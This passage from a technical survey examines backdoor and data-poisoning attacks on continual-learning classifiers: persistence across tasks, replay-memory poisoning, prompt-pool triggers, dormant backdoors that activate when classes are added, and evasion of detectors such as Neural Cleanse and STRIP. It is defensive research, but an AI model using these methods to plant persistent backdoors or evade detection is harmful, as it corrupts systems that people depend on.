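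Three things limit what the 90% figure shows. Both attackers can do more than corrupt data, unlike the attacker in the 2022 fine-tuning study. Some of the models also performed poorly before any attack. DGR scored only 22% to 37% on PermutedMNIST, so a high attack success rate there is weak evidence about a useful system. Attack success also declined slowly, by up to 1.4 points per task on PermutedMNIST under EWC. At a steady 1.4 points per task, an attack that started at 90% would take about 29 tasks to fall below 50%, and the experiments stopped at ten.

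Guo and colleagues also gave the model the task's identity at test time, which is the easiest setting. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted the single-task attack to graph networks, which classify items partly by their links to others. The attack kept 78% to 85% success when the task's identity was given, but only 3% to 6% in the harder class-incremental setting. Clean accuracy also collapsed there, on one dataset from 78% to 39%, so the low success rate is weak evidence of protection. The class-incremental setting isn't a defence in itself, because their own attack, which also controls the first task's training, kept at least 95% success there with little loss of clean accuracy.

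A moderate backdoor success rate can be misleading when each task has only two classes, because a model that ignored the trigger and picked classes at random could score about 50%. In the *BadGCL* tests, the ordinary graph backdoors ended at roughly 47% to 69% when the model was given the task identity.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. On a two-class tumour-detection task, an older attack scored 57% on the usual measure, which also counts images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. Counting only the images that the trigger changed to that class reduced the score to 1.9%.

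### A backdoor as the first task

Stable neurons are one way for a backdoor to survive. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, found another by treating the attack as continual learning. The backdoor is the first task and fine-tuning on clean data is the second. An attacker who controls the whole training process can simulate this fine-tuning before releasing the model and use continual learning methods to preserve the backdoor.

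A standard approximation shows how this differs from the approach of Guo and colleagues. Suppose that the backdoor works well and that an update then moves each weight $i$ by $\Delta_i$. If one ignores interactions between weights, the error on triggered inputs rises by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

where $h_i$ measures how sharply that error increases as weight $i$ moves away from its current value. The sum stays small if the weights that the backdoor depends on hardly move, which is what stable neurons provide. It also stays small if the $h_i$ are small, so that the weights can move without much effect. Researchers call such a region flat, and Pham and colleagues used a training method that seeks flat regions.

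The table gives the attack success rates they measured for a fixed-patch trigger on CIFAR-10 after a defender fine-tuned the model on clean data, either in the ordinary way or with a stronger method that also seeks flat regions.

| How the attacker trained the model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Stronger fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean data together | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Backdoor first, then clean data | 23.2% | 2.8% |
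| Backdoor first, then clean data with EWC | 40.5% | 6.1% |
| Backdoor first, then clean data with A-GEM | 50.9% | 13.6% |
| Backdoor first in a flat region, then clean data with EWC | 100% | 100% |

Continual learning methods alone helped the backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning but not the stronger kind. With the flat region added, it survived both.

Another of their comparisons is close to a direct test of whether a penalty on weight changes, in this case EWC, protects a backdoor. They started from a poisoned model in a flat region and trained it on clean data with unusually large steps. The backdoor's success rate fell to 7% without EWC but stayed at 82% with it. EWC also reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 85%, so it resisted the new learning as well. Both rounds of training used the same ten classes, and a sequence of new tasks might move the weights differently.

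Ordinary backdoors don't always fade, either. On a traffic-sign dataset, one backdoor still worked 93% of the time after fine-tuning with small steps, but only 3% of the time after fine-tuning with larger steps. Clean updates can weaken a backdoor, but they may have almost no effect on it if the model changes very little from month to month.

### Erased or suppressed?

Guo and colleagues write that large weight changes erase ordinary triggers. As evidence, they report that the attack success rate fell and the trigger lost its influence on the output. This doesn't rule out that part of the backdoor remains in the weights.

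Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that backdoors remained in models after defenders applied standard methods to remove them, and that small changes to the original trigger could reactivate them. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) likewise warns that a very low attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor has been removed.

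One way to test whether a backdoor was removed or only suppressed is to measure how readily the model relearns the attack. If the backdoor is gone, a cleaned model should need as much new poisoned data as a model that never had one. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) briefly retrained cleaned models on data containing a small number of poisoned samples. Attack success rose above 80% in most cases, while the same retraining largely failed to implant the attack in models that had never had a backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that one pass through five poisoned examples raised attack success from 0% to 100% in a cleaned language-model adapter (a small set of extra weights), while success stayed at 0% in a model without the backdoor.

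A defence had cleaned these models, so the results don't show what happens when later tasks weaken a backdoor. Drift could remove it more thoroughly, because drift can change weights throughout the network over many updates. In the bowl-shaped case that Li, Bhagoji and colleagues analysed, fine-tuning returns the model to its clean state. But the *BadGCL* experiments hint that later training can also strengthen a backdoor. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the fifth, tenth or fifteenth of 20 tasks with the attacked first task, in what they describe as a benign revisit, the backdoor's success rate rose each time.

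It is therefore safer to describe the ordinary backdoors in the study by Guo and colleagues as weakened than as erased. A relearning test comparing those models with a never-poisoned model trained on the same tasks would show which description is right.

### What a scan can certify

Guo and colleagues tested their single-task attack against two defences, using ResNet18 on SplitCIFAR10 with LwF. SentiNet finds the part of an image that most affects the model's answer and checks whether pasting it onto other images produces the same answer. I-BAU searches for small changes to the input that would set off a backdoor, then retrains the model to resist them. SentiNet lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 89.5%, and I-BAU lowered it to 88%. Average clean accuracy fell by more, from 83% to 81% with SentiNet and 79% with I-BAU.

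They had tuned the attack against both defences beforehand, so the result shows that an attacker who knows which checks to expect can prepare for them. It doesn't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who hadn't prepared. Pruning, which they didn't test, would probably work poorly in either case, because it removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and this attack uses neurons that the clean task needs.

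Even a perfect scan covers only one version of the model. The single-task attack can prepare the weights for a task that the model hasn't learned yet, so the backdoor does nothing until that task arrives.

Jin and colleagues tested a similar danger in image encoders. Their attacker plants a backdoor, trains the encoder to hide it and releases the encoder. When a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data, this activates the backdoor. The attack's success rate was on average 57 points higher in the fine-tuned encoder than in the released one. Six of the seven defences they tried either failed to remove the backdoor reliably or damaged the model too much, and the seventh works only on one family of encoders.

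Such an attacker has to guess the kind of task in advance and collect similar data. Drift can also defeat such attacks. An earlier attack relied on users freezing some layers, and its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when all the layers could change.

An update that removes data can activate a backdoor, just as one that adds data can. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that certain training examples suppress. When the model's owner later deletes those examples' influence, for instance at a contributor's request, the backdoor starts to work.

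So a defender has to scan again after every update, and fading makes that harder. Trigger reconstruction needs a pattern that works on almost any image, but a partly faded backdoor works on only some. When Li, Bhagoji and colleagues lowered the required success rate in Neural Cleanse to 50%, the average suspicion score for clean models rose to 2.27, above the threshold of 2 at which the method reports a backdoor. Updates can also make other kinds of detector outdated by changing the internal features they rely on.

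Rollback, which restores the weights saved before a suspect update, is also risky. If the backdoor entered earlier than the defender thinks, those weights may contain it at closer to full strength.

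## Experiments on replay: when stored examples reinforce an attack and when they dilute it

A model keeps training on a poisoned image in its replay memory after the task that introduced the image has ended. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of the 10,000 images in the first task. The system stores 500 examples, divides the space equally among past tasks and picks images at random, so about 25 of the 500 images stored after the first task are poisoned. Four clean tasks of the same size follow. The model makes one pass through each task's images, which takes 313 steps at 32 images per step, and every step also replays 32 stored images.

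| Later task | Poisoned share of the memory | Poisoned images replayed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 501 |
| Second | 2.5% | 250 |
| Third | 1.7% | 167 |
| Fourth | 1.25% | 125 |

The poisoned share of the replay memory falls because every finished task gets an equal part of the space. Even so, the model trains on poisoned images about 1,040 more times through replay, roughly twice as many as in the first task's single pass.

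In general, let $r$ be the number of images replayed per step, $S$ the number of steps per task and $q$ the poisoned share of the first task. After $n$ later tasks, the expected number of extra exposures is

$$E = r\,S\,q\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right) \approx r\,S\,q\,(\ln n + 0.58)$$

So exposure grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Ten clean tasks would give about 1,470 extra exposures, and a hundred would give about 2,600. The total keeps growing, but each doubling of the number of tasks adds only about 350 exposures.

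Whether exposure grows logarithmically depends on the system's design. Some systems add the whole memory to each new task's data and never reduce the number of examples stored for old classes. Each stored example then appears once in every training pass, so its exposure grows linearly with the number of tasks.

These counts can make replay look worse than it is. Training a fixed model for three passes over the same 50,000 images would use poisoned images 1,500 times, close to the continual learner's total of about 1,540. Replay also includes 19 clean images from the first task for every poisoned one. If the attacker labelled some 7s as 6s, replaying correctly labelled 7s should dilute the error. Clean images do less to counter a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

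### A memory in which every label is wrong

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. Their model classified network connection records as harmless or as one of seven kinds of attack. They split about 1.14 million records into four tasks of two classes each, with harmless traffic only in the first. After each task, the system stored 1%, 5% or 10% of every class's training examples, and the model trained on these together with the new data in the next task.

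The attacker could write to the memory and, each time the system rebuilt it, replaced every stored label with a different one chosen at random. Final accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% with the smallest memory and 0.52% with the two larger ones. The memory sizes were 1%, 5% and 10%, which the paper calls "poison rates" even though every stored label was wrong in all three cases.

A model trained without replay also scored 0.52%. A model would get this score if it classified every record from the last task correctly and all others incorrectly, because that task's two classes make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test records.

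The poisoned model probably learned the newest attacks and misclassified nearly all the older traffic, as the flipped labels had trained it to do. Ariffin and colleagues conclude instead that it could no longer learn even the current task and put almost everything into one class, but their macro-F1 results suggest otherwise. Macro-F1 is the average over the eight classes of a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the model finds most of a class and rarely puts other traffic in it. Without replay, macro-F1 was 0.0014, about what a model would get by putting everything into one small class. With the flipped labels it was 0.21, so the eight scores add up to about 1.7. The six older classes had almost no correct answers and can have added very little to that total, so both classes of the last task must have scored fairly well.

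The attack destroyed the benefit of replay, which an operator would notice at once, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the model from learning new data. The experiment flipped every stored label, so it doesn't show what happens if only 5% or 20% of them are wrong. It used one dataset and one random seed, and included no defences.

A second experiment gave the attacker the same access, but the attack was harder to notice. The attacker altered the timing features of some stored records and labelled them harmless, so that attacks with the same timing would also pass. Overall accuracy stayed at 99.9% with the smallest memory and 97.8% with the largest. Six of the nine reported success rates were between 95% and 100%. The other three were 150%, 199% and 220%, which are impossible. Ariffin and colleagues explain that they estimated success by subtracting a clean model's errors, and that this failed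 when there were very few altered records or when the same class was attacked twice. The other six rates come from the same estimator, so they are less certain too. Because the attacker returned after every task, the experiment doesn't show how long one corruption of the memory would last.

### Generators that lose the trigger

An attacker can corrupt generative replay, which stores no images, by poisoning the data its generator learns from. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) shows that this can make a model learn a task normally and forget it later.

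Some of the images in each task carry a faint pattern and a wrong label, and the pattern differs from image to image. While the task is current, the classifier learns to link the wrong label to the pattern, so it still classifies ordinary images correctly. The generator, trained on the same data, reproduces the wrong labels but mostly loses the patterns. When the next task begins, the classifier trains on generated images that have the wrong labels but mostly lack the patterns, and it starts to make mistakes on ordinary images after the defender has discarded the original data.

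Kang and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, split into five tasks of two digits each. Accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%, while accuracy on past tasks fell to about 25% when a quarter of the images had a pattern and a wrong label. Past-task accuracy fell to about 30% with 15% of the images poisoned, and stayed above 70% with 5% poisoned. Flipping a quarter of the labels without adding a pattern would have been easy to notice, because accuracy on the current task dropped below 20% from the second task onwards.

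The wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. If a quarter of the 0s come back labelled as 1s, three quarters still have the right label, and a classifier would normally learn the majority answer. Kang and colleagues found that the generator did not mislabel a high share of its images. They also point to image quality, since training on poisoned data mixed features of one digit into another and turned the patterns into noise.

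Their evidence that the generator loses the patterns is more direct. They trained a detector to find the patterns in generated images. When 90% of the training images carried a varying pattern, only about 40% of the generated ones did, whereas a fixed white square in the corner appeared at almost its original rate. In a new classifier trained on the generated images, the square still set off the backdoor every time, but the varying patterns never did. The generator easily reproduced shapes with random colours and positions, so a pattern had to vary with the image itself to be lost.

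Generative replay can therefore preserve a backdoor or cause forgetting instead, depending on what the generator can reproduce. In the heat maps by Guo and colleagues, ordinary triggers lost their influence under generative replay, which seems to conflict with the result for the white square. But they used colour photographs, which are much harder to generate than digits, and trained the model on several further tasks.

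Attackers may not need such elaborate patterns. *PACOL* (Li and Ditzler, 2023) reports that flipping labels does significantly more damage in continual learning than in training on all the data at once. Adding even a few mislabelled examples of an old task to later tasks could cause serious forgetting. The paper also introduces a less visible attack that leaves the labels correct and needs no old data, and tests it on generative replay and regularisation-based methods.

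### Clean examples can confine the damage

The best evidence that replay can help the defender comes from an appendix to *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, by Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025). They blurred training images in the third of SplitCIFAR10's five tasks, either in both of its classes or in only one, and kept the labels correct and the test images clean. Most of their experiments used methods that store no images, such as LwF, but they repeated the attack on a model that stored 2,000 images and otherwise trained normally.

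The table shows how much the attack changed accuracy at the end of the sequence, in percentage points.

| Training method and attack | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, both classes blurred | −10.3 | −3.2 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| LwF, one class blurred | −8.3 | −18.5 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| Memory, both classes blurred | −74.8 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −14.5 |
| Memory, one class blurred | about −40 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −7.8 |

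With the memory, the attack did almost no harm to the other tasks. The same was true on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Pawlak and colleagues explain that stored images from earlier tasks make training more like training on all the data at once, where the damage also stays within the poisoned classes.

But accuracy on the poisoned task itself fell much further with the memory. When both of the task's classes were blurred, it fell from 74.8% to zero, compared with a fall from 50.2% to 39.9% under LwF. This is probably because the stored images from other tasks are sharp, so the model learns to recognise the poisoned classes by their blur and assigns sharp test images of those classes to other tasks. Training on all the data at once led to the same failure, with accuracy on the poisoned task falling from 93.6% to 0.1%.

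The loss over all five tasks was therefore larger with the memory in one case and smaller in the other, although the model with the memory remained more accurate overall in both. The two models also differ in more than the memory, because only LwF restrains changes to its outputs.

Pawlak and colleagues call the main condition for this protection unrealistic. Their attacker poisons only one task, so every image stored before that task is certain to be clean. After the attack, the memory presumably also contained blurred images, yet performance on later tasks didn't suffer. That suggests a memory can contain some poisoned images without harming later tasks, at least for this kind of attack.

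An attacker who has the model's weights, which Pawlak and colleagues' attacker did not, can overcome some of this protection. In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2024) designed poison that makes a model forget earlier tasks, using only the model's current weights and the latest task's data. The poison degraded methods with a replay memory as well as regularisation-based ones.

Clean replay may even help plant a backdoor. Umer and Polikar argue in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* that an attacker can exploit the generated images that replay an old task by hiding a few marked images from that task in the current data. The model then sees the same kind of image with and without the mark, which could help it learn that the mark determines the label.

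### Timing, access and selection

These experiments disagree in large part because they differ in when the memory was filled, who could write to it and how the system chose its contents. The worked example shows how much each of these matters.

Replay adds about 1,040 exposures if the attacker poisons the first of the five tasks, but only about 290 if the attacker poisons the third. Every stored image replayed during the third task is then clean. Poison in the last task is never replayed unless the sequence continues. A memory filled before the attack can therefore help the defender, but one filled during the attack keeps the poison in training.

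Write access to the stored examples makes a much larger difference. An attacker who could corrupt all 500 after every task, as in the intrusion-detection study, would get about 40,000 poisoned exposures instead of 1,040. Results for such an attacker are weak evidence about one who can only contribute data.

The selection rule can strengthen or weaken an attack. If it stored poisoned images at four times their natural rate, exposure would rise to about 4,200, and if it never selected them, exposure would be zero. Even rules that look harmless may favour poison. Some methods replay the stored examples whose error the next update would increase most, because the model seems about to forget them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, point out that the error on a wrongly labelled example also rises when the model is learning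 the right answer. Extra replay then reinforces the mistake. The same could happen with a backdoor. As clean tasks weaken it, the error on stored images with the trigger rises, and the system may replay them more often.

An attacker can also target the choice of which stored examples are replayed. Sharshar and colleagues found that such attacks lower final accuracy even when the examples are genuine.

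However, exposure does not necessarily mean harm. None of these studies compared how long the same backdoor lasted in the same model with and without replay. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether replay protects a backdoor.

### Cleaning and weighting the memory

Alfous and Kuniyilh propose checking stored examples before each reuse, replaying old or untrusted ones less often, and deliberately letting the model forget a little. They didn't test any of these ideas, and they describe attack-resistant replay as an open problem.

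Suppose the system in the worked example weighted replay by age, giving each task half the share of the task after it. The four later tasks would then replay about 770 poisoned images instead of 1,040, and the total would never exceed about 810, however many tasks followed. But replay of clean images from the first task would fall in the same proportion. By the fourth later task, the first task's share of replay would be one fifteenth instead of a quarter, so the model would be more likely to forget that task.

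Researchers have tested several ways of cleaning the memory, but mostly against annotation mistakes:

- *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021) filters out likely wrong labels before examples enter the memory. It reports that wrong labels make forgetting worse.
- *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) switches replay on and off in alternate passes through the data. The periods of forgetting help to separate wrongly labelled examples from correct ones.
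- *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) scores each incoming example with models trained at two different times. If the two scores agree, the example goes into a clean or a noisy memory. Otherwise the system discards it.
- *ErrorEraser* (2025) looks for likely wrong labels in the incoming tasks and then tries to erase what the model learned from them.

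These methods may work less well against a backdoor. Random mistakes are hard for a model to learn because they have little in common, but triggered images share a pattern and a label, and the model can learn the connection quickly. A filter that selects examples with confident and stable answers might therefore put triggered images in the clean memory.

Sun and colleagues' method has a similar limit. It compares each stored example with others that have similar representations and calculates

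$$\tilde\delta_i = \frac{\delta_i + n_i a_i}{1+n_i}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the increase in error that the next update would cause on example $i$, $a_i$ is the weighted average increase among the other stored examples, and $n_i$ is their total weight, with closer examples counting more. An isolated mistake might have $\delta_i = 3$ while its neighbours, with a total weight of 4, average −0.5. The formula reduces its score to 0.2, so the system has little reason to replay it more often. But if the neighbours are also triggered images whose error rises by 3, the score stays at 3. In tests with 20% to 60% of the labels wrong at random, the method improved three replay methods at moderate and high noise. Sun and colleagues warn that systematic corruption can remain, and a backdoor is systematic by design.

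Another approach is to choose which examples to store with a separate model that doesn't change. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen, pretrained encoder to compare images, divides the memory about equally among classes, and avoids storing isolated images or near-duplicates. Poison in the data stream can't change this encoder, though the encoder could already contain a backdoor.

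One study compared eight rules for choosing which CIFAR-100 images to store for replay, with room for only 100. With some labels wrong, final accuracy ranged from 51.8% to 62.1%, depending on the rule. The range was almost as wide on the ordinary balanced stream, from 52.6% to 61.6%, and no rule's accuracy differed by as much as two points between the two streams. The choice of rule therefore affects accuracy in general, but these results are weak evidence that any of the rules resists bad labels, and the tests included no attacker.

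Trials against deliberate poisoning are rarer. Lin and colleagues included purification in a defence they tested against backdoors, and Kang and colleagues tried filtering outliers from the replayed images to counter their own attack on generative replay. The filter easily removed clean images with flipped labels, the kind of error that most of the cleaning methods target. It helped only a little against the actual attack, and accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50%, even when the filter removed about as large a share of images as the attacker had poisoned.

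## Experiments on shared features: how one corrupted representation can affect later tasks

An attack on one task can affect later tasks through shared features, even when no data are stored. If the network learns a corrupted feature from one task, it may reuse that feature in later tasks whose own data are clean.

An attack spreads only if the model also fails on inputs from tasks whose own data were clean. A backdoor that survives an update but works only on the poisoned task has persisted, as it would in a fixed model, but has not spread.

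### What later tasks reuse

Many recent systems start from a pretrained backbone and freeze it, so every task inherits any backdoor it contains. A defender can inspect the frozen backbone with checks designed for fixed models before the first task, and afterwards only has to confirm that its weights haven't changed.

Adapters are small trainable modules added to the backbone. Lin and colleagues give each task its own module. If $F$ is the frozen backbone and $G_i$ the module for task $i$, that task's classifier receives

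$$h_i(x) = [\,F(x)\,;\;G_i(F(x))\,]$$

which is the backbone's features followed by the module's. A later task inherits $F$ but nothing from earlier modules, so a defender can test or delete one module by itself. Every module also receives the image only through $F$, so a trigger that leaves $F(x)$ unchanged can't affect any task. Systems that merge adapters or train one adapter on many tasks lose this separation.

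A class prototype is the average feature vector of a class. Lin and colleagues compare each test image with all the stored prototypes and send it to the module for the nearest one. Adding a class leaves the old prototypes unchanged, and averaging dilutes the effect of poisoned images. If every feature vector has length 1 and a share $q$ of a class is poisoned, the average moves by at most $2q$ before the system rescales it. With 5% of the class poisoned, that limit is 0.1, while the prototypes of two classes that share no features are about 1.4 apart. While the task's data are still available, a defender can recompute the prototype without the suspect images and measure how far it moves.

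Prompts are more exposed. In this context a prompt isn't text but a short set of trainable vectors that the system feeds into the backbone together with the image. L2P, the earliest continual learner of this kind, keeps a pool of prompts, each with a key $k_i$. The backbone first turns the image into a query $q(x)$, and the system then picks the few prompts whose keys have the highest similarity to it:

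$$\gamma(q(x),k_i) = \frac{q(x)\cdot k_i}{\|q(x)\|\,\|k_i\|}$$

Later tasks use prompts that earlier tasks trained, and retrain them. A defender can record which prompts each image selects.

### Twenty-five images from one supplier

Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025), in *Attack on Prompt*, tested whether poison in one class could reach other classes through such a pool. They assume that a different supplier provides each class and that privacy rules forbid the learner from keeping the data. The attacker is one of these suppliers and can't see the model, the training process or anyone else's data, and can't change labels. This attacker is much weaker than those in Guo and colleagues' study, who controlled the training of at least one task.

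The attacker adds a faint pattern to at most 25 images and makes the pattern three times stronger at test time. In ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, 25 images make up 0.1% of the data but about a fifth of an average class. In CUB200, a set of bird photographs, 25 images make up 0.5% of the data and nearly the whole class, so a defense that clusters the class's images and flags the smaller group would flag the clean ones.

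The attack changes which prompts the system selects. The system draws on prompts from across the pool for clean images, but keeps selecting the same ones for images with the trigger. Training on the poisoned images links those prompts to the attacker's class. Because the selection depends on the trigger rather than the object shown, the effect carries over to classes from other suppliers. The attacker doesn't need those suppliers' images to develop the trigger, and two different public collections worked about equally well as substitutes.

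The table gives the attack success rate on ImageNet-R at the end of training, averaged over all tasks. The attacker's class was in the first task.

| Learner | Distinguishing feature | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | Uses the few best-matching prompts | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DualPrompt | Has shared and task-specific prompts | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| HiDe-Prompt | Uses a differently pretrained backbone | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
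| CODA-Prompt | Mixes all the prompts, with weights | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

Clean accuracy fell by about one point at most. The attack's success rate averaged 99.6% over ten tasks, so it must have been at least about 95% on each one, including the tasks that the model learned later from clean data. The attack also worked on classes learned before the attacker's class. When that class was in the last of ten tasks, L2P assigned 99.9% of triggered images to it, nearly all of them from earlier tasks.

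As a control, Nguyen and colleagues also tested the triggered images on models that had never trained on poisoned data. Triggers developed with the usual training objective fooled these clean models 34% to 97% of the time. Such a trigger exploits features the clean model already has, so it could appear to persist through every update even though the attacker planted nothing. With a different objective, the success rate on clean models fell to zero, and the figures in the table come from these triggers.

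The study did not include a fixed model trained on the same images, which might well have shown the same spread from one class to all the others. It does show that a clean, frozen backbone is not enough protection when tasks share other trainable parts.

The CODA-Prompt result complicates the claim that sharing helps an attacker. CODA-Prompt shares its prompts most widely, since every image uses all of them, yet it resisted the attack best over 20 tasks. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the clean prompts still influence the answer when the trigger is present. The attacker had also prepared the trigger on a copy of L2P, which may account for part of the gap.

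### Ordinary triggers fade here too

Narcissus, an older attack with similar access, did about as well as the new one after the first task but then declined sharply. After five tasks on CUB200, its success rate was between 10% and 58%, depending on the learner and the public images used, while the new attack's rate stayed above 99.9%. Both attacks used the same shared prompts and backbone, so reusing those components across tasks isn't enough to preserve a backdoor. The new attacker had repeatedly adjusted the trigger against a stand-in model that kept learning, and so selected a pattern that later updates would not disturb.

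Two attacks published in 2026 rely on similar preparation. *Anchoring Bias* describes a backdoor that makes models handling both images and text give answers that are unfair to particular groups. According to the paper, older backdoors fade because they depend on features that only one task needs, which later training can overwrite. A backdoor that depends on features every task needs is more likely to last, because overwriting those features would raise the error on every task.

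*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* locates such features in the shallow layers, nearest the input. It also reports that the neurons most important to a task do not stay stable in the class-incremental setting. That would explain why the attack that relied on stable neurons largely failed in the *BadGCL* tests of that setting.

The result is harder to reconcile with the weight measurements by Guo and colleagues, in which the earlier layers usually changed more than the later ones. Both findings could be right, because weights can change a lot while the features that matter to old tasks stay much the same. An update $\Delta$ to a layer's weights doesn't change its output for an input $h$ if $\Delta h = 0$, however large $\Delta$ is. Guo and colleagues also gave their models the task's identity, which may put different demands on the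 early layers.

Gao and Liu's 2025 attack, published in the journal *Neural Networks*, also relies on stable features. Their backdoor ties inputs containing the trigger to anchor features, so it can still produce the attacker's answer when the set of labels changes from task to task. According to Li and colleagues in *BadGCL*, the attacker must be able to intervene during several tasks, which a supplier of one class could not do.

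When Lin and colleagues retested this anchored attack on four learners that keep stored examples, using three image collections, its success rate ranged from 1.1% to 51.2%. An ordinary patch did better in three of the twelve combinations. On CIFAR-10 with a learner called GEM, for example, the patch succeeded 47.2% of the time and the anchored attack 10.8%. The anchored attack did best on Tiny-ImageNet with a learner called DER, where it succeeded 51.2% of the time and the patch 28.2%. But clean accuracy there dropped from 68.2% to 46.8%, which an operator would notice.

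Each figure comes from a single run with every task poisoned, so none measures persistence. Anchoring a trigger in stable features may plausibly make it persist, but these numbers aren't evidence that this works on every learner.

### When the pretrained model is the source

An attacker who publishes a pretrained model can affect every task later built on it. *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, first published in 2022) studies a backdoor that does nothing until the model's owner adds new classes.

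A classifier gives each class $j$ a raw score $z_j$ and then converts the scores to probabilities. In this attack, the trigger lowers the raw scores of all existing classes by about the same amount $c$. If the amounts are exactly equal, the probabilities don't change at all:

$$\frac{e^{z_j-c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k-c}} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The released model therefore gives the same answers with the trigger as without it. Trigger reconstruction can't find the trigger because it doesn't make the model assign images to any particular class.

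Then the owner teaches the model new classes from clean data. If the trigger doesn't also lower the new classes' scores, it multiplies the odds in their favour by $e^c$. Suppose the extended model gives an ordinary image of an old class a 1% chance of belonging to one of the new classes. With $c = 10$, adding the trigger raises that to more than 99%. The attacker doesn't have to know which classes the owner will add.

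Jiang and colleagues report very high success with several datasets and incremental learning methods, and say that the attack evades Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and STRIP, a method that checks incoming images while the model is in use. Extending the model makes the backdoor work, so reuse here does more than spread or preserve a fault. A defender who looked at raw scores instead of probabilities might notice images whose old scores are all unusually low. However, images of unfamiliar objects may produce similar scores, and the defender could not see this pattern until triggered images arrived.

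If the owner freezes a poisoned backbone, the backdoor stays almost intact under a new output layer, as Peng and colleagues found in their tests. Adding more output layers for later tasks would presumably not remove it either. If the backbone keeps training, the outcome is much less certain. Jin and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can activate a hidden backdoor, but they didn't follow it through a sequence of tasks. The 2026 attacks on continual learners lasted through several tasks, but the one built on shallow layers enters through early training data, not through a published encoder. There is still little evidence on how long a poisoned encoder stays dangerous when all its weights change over ten or twenty clean tasks.

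### Where sharing stops short of spreading

Poison in one task's data can reach another task only if the tasks share something that training can change. A frozen, trusted backbone with separate modules removes shared trainable parts, but one path remains because all the classes compete for the same test images. An attacker who supplies most of a class's data can move its prototype close to another class's, so that the system sends some of the other class's images to the wrong module. Deleting the false prototype ends the damage, because the errors come from comparing images against it.

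Tasks that share a network may also use different parts of it. Guo and colleagues found little overlap between the important neurons of different tasks, so a backdoor confined to one task's neurons could stay in place for a long time without affecting the other tasks. The prompt attack overcame this lack of overlap by steering every triggered image to the same prompts, which clean images don't share.

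The evidence on poison without a trigger is also mixed. In experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, blurring one class harmed later, clean tasks under LwF but not with a replay memory, although both models shared features across tasks. Sharing features therefore wasn't enough to predict whether the damage would spread, which also depended on how the learner trained them.

### Why repair is expensive

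A defender has to detect a corrupted shared feature before repairing it. *Attack On Prompt* (2024), a longer version of the prompt study, reports tests of two detection methods on L2P. Neural Cleanse, applied after the first, fifth and tenth tasks, did not flag the model. STRIP blends a suspect image with clean ones and checks whether the model's predictions stay unusually constant. It could not distinguish attacked models from clean models at any stage.

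Suppose the defender finds the fault anyway. If $h(x)$ is the shared representation and $w_k$ the output weights of a class from task $k$, the model's score for that class is $w_k\cdot h(x)$. A repair that changes the representation by $d(x)$ changes the score by

$$w_k\cdot d(x)$$

in every task at once. The defender can adjust $w_k$ for tasks whose data are still available. For the others, the old output weights now receive features that they were never fitted to, and there are no examples for correcting or even measuring the error. Replacing a poisoned backbone is worse still, because the prototypes, prompts and adapters all depend on the features of the old one.

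In the longer version of the prompt study, L2P had a clean accuracy of 62.4% after learning ten tasks, and the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,200 clean images, about six per class, reduced the attack's success rate only to 97.0% after twenty passes. Feature shift tuning, which reinitializes the output layer and pushes it away from its old weights while the model retrains, reduced the success rate to zero, but clean accuracy fell to 56.9% after ten passes and 53.8% after twenty. With 600 images, about three per class, accuracy was only 40.5% in one setting.

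Feature shift tuning retrains more than the output layer, so its success is consistent with the earlier argument that a new output layer can't fix a corrupted representation. The method also needs images from all ten tasks, which this scenario's privacy rules forbid anyone to keep. Neither detector raised an alarm, so a defender would have to accept the loss of accuracy without knowing whether there was an attack.

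Pham and colleagues attribute the success of fine-tuning defences mainly to catastrophic forgetting, which continual learning methods are meant to prevent. A defender can relax that protection during the repair, at the expense of old tasks, or keep it and risk protecting the backdoor. One way to limit forgetting is to remove from each update the part that would disturb old knowledge. If $P$ picks out the directions that old tasks use, a proposed repair $r$ becomes

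$$r_{\text{allowed}} = (I-P)\,r$$

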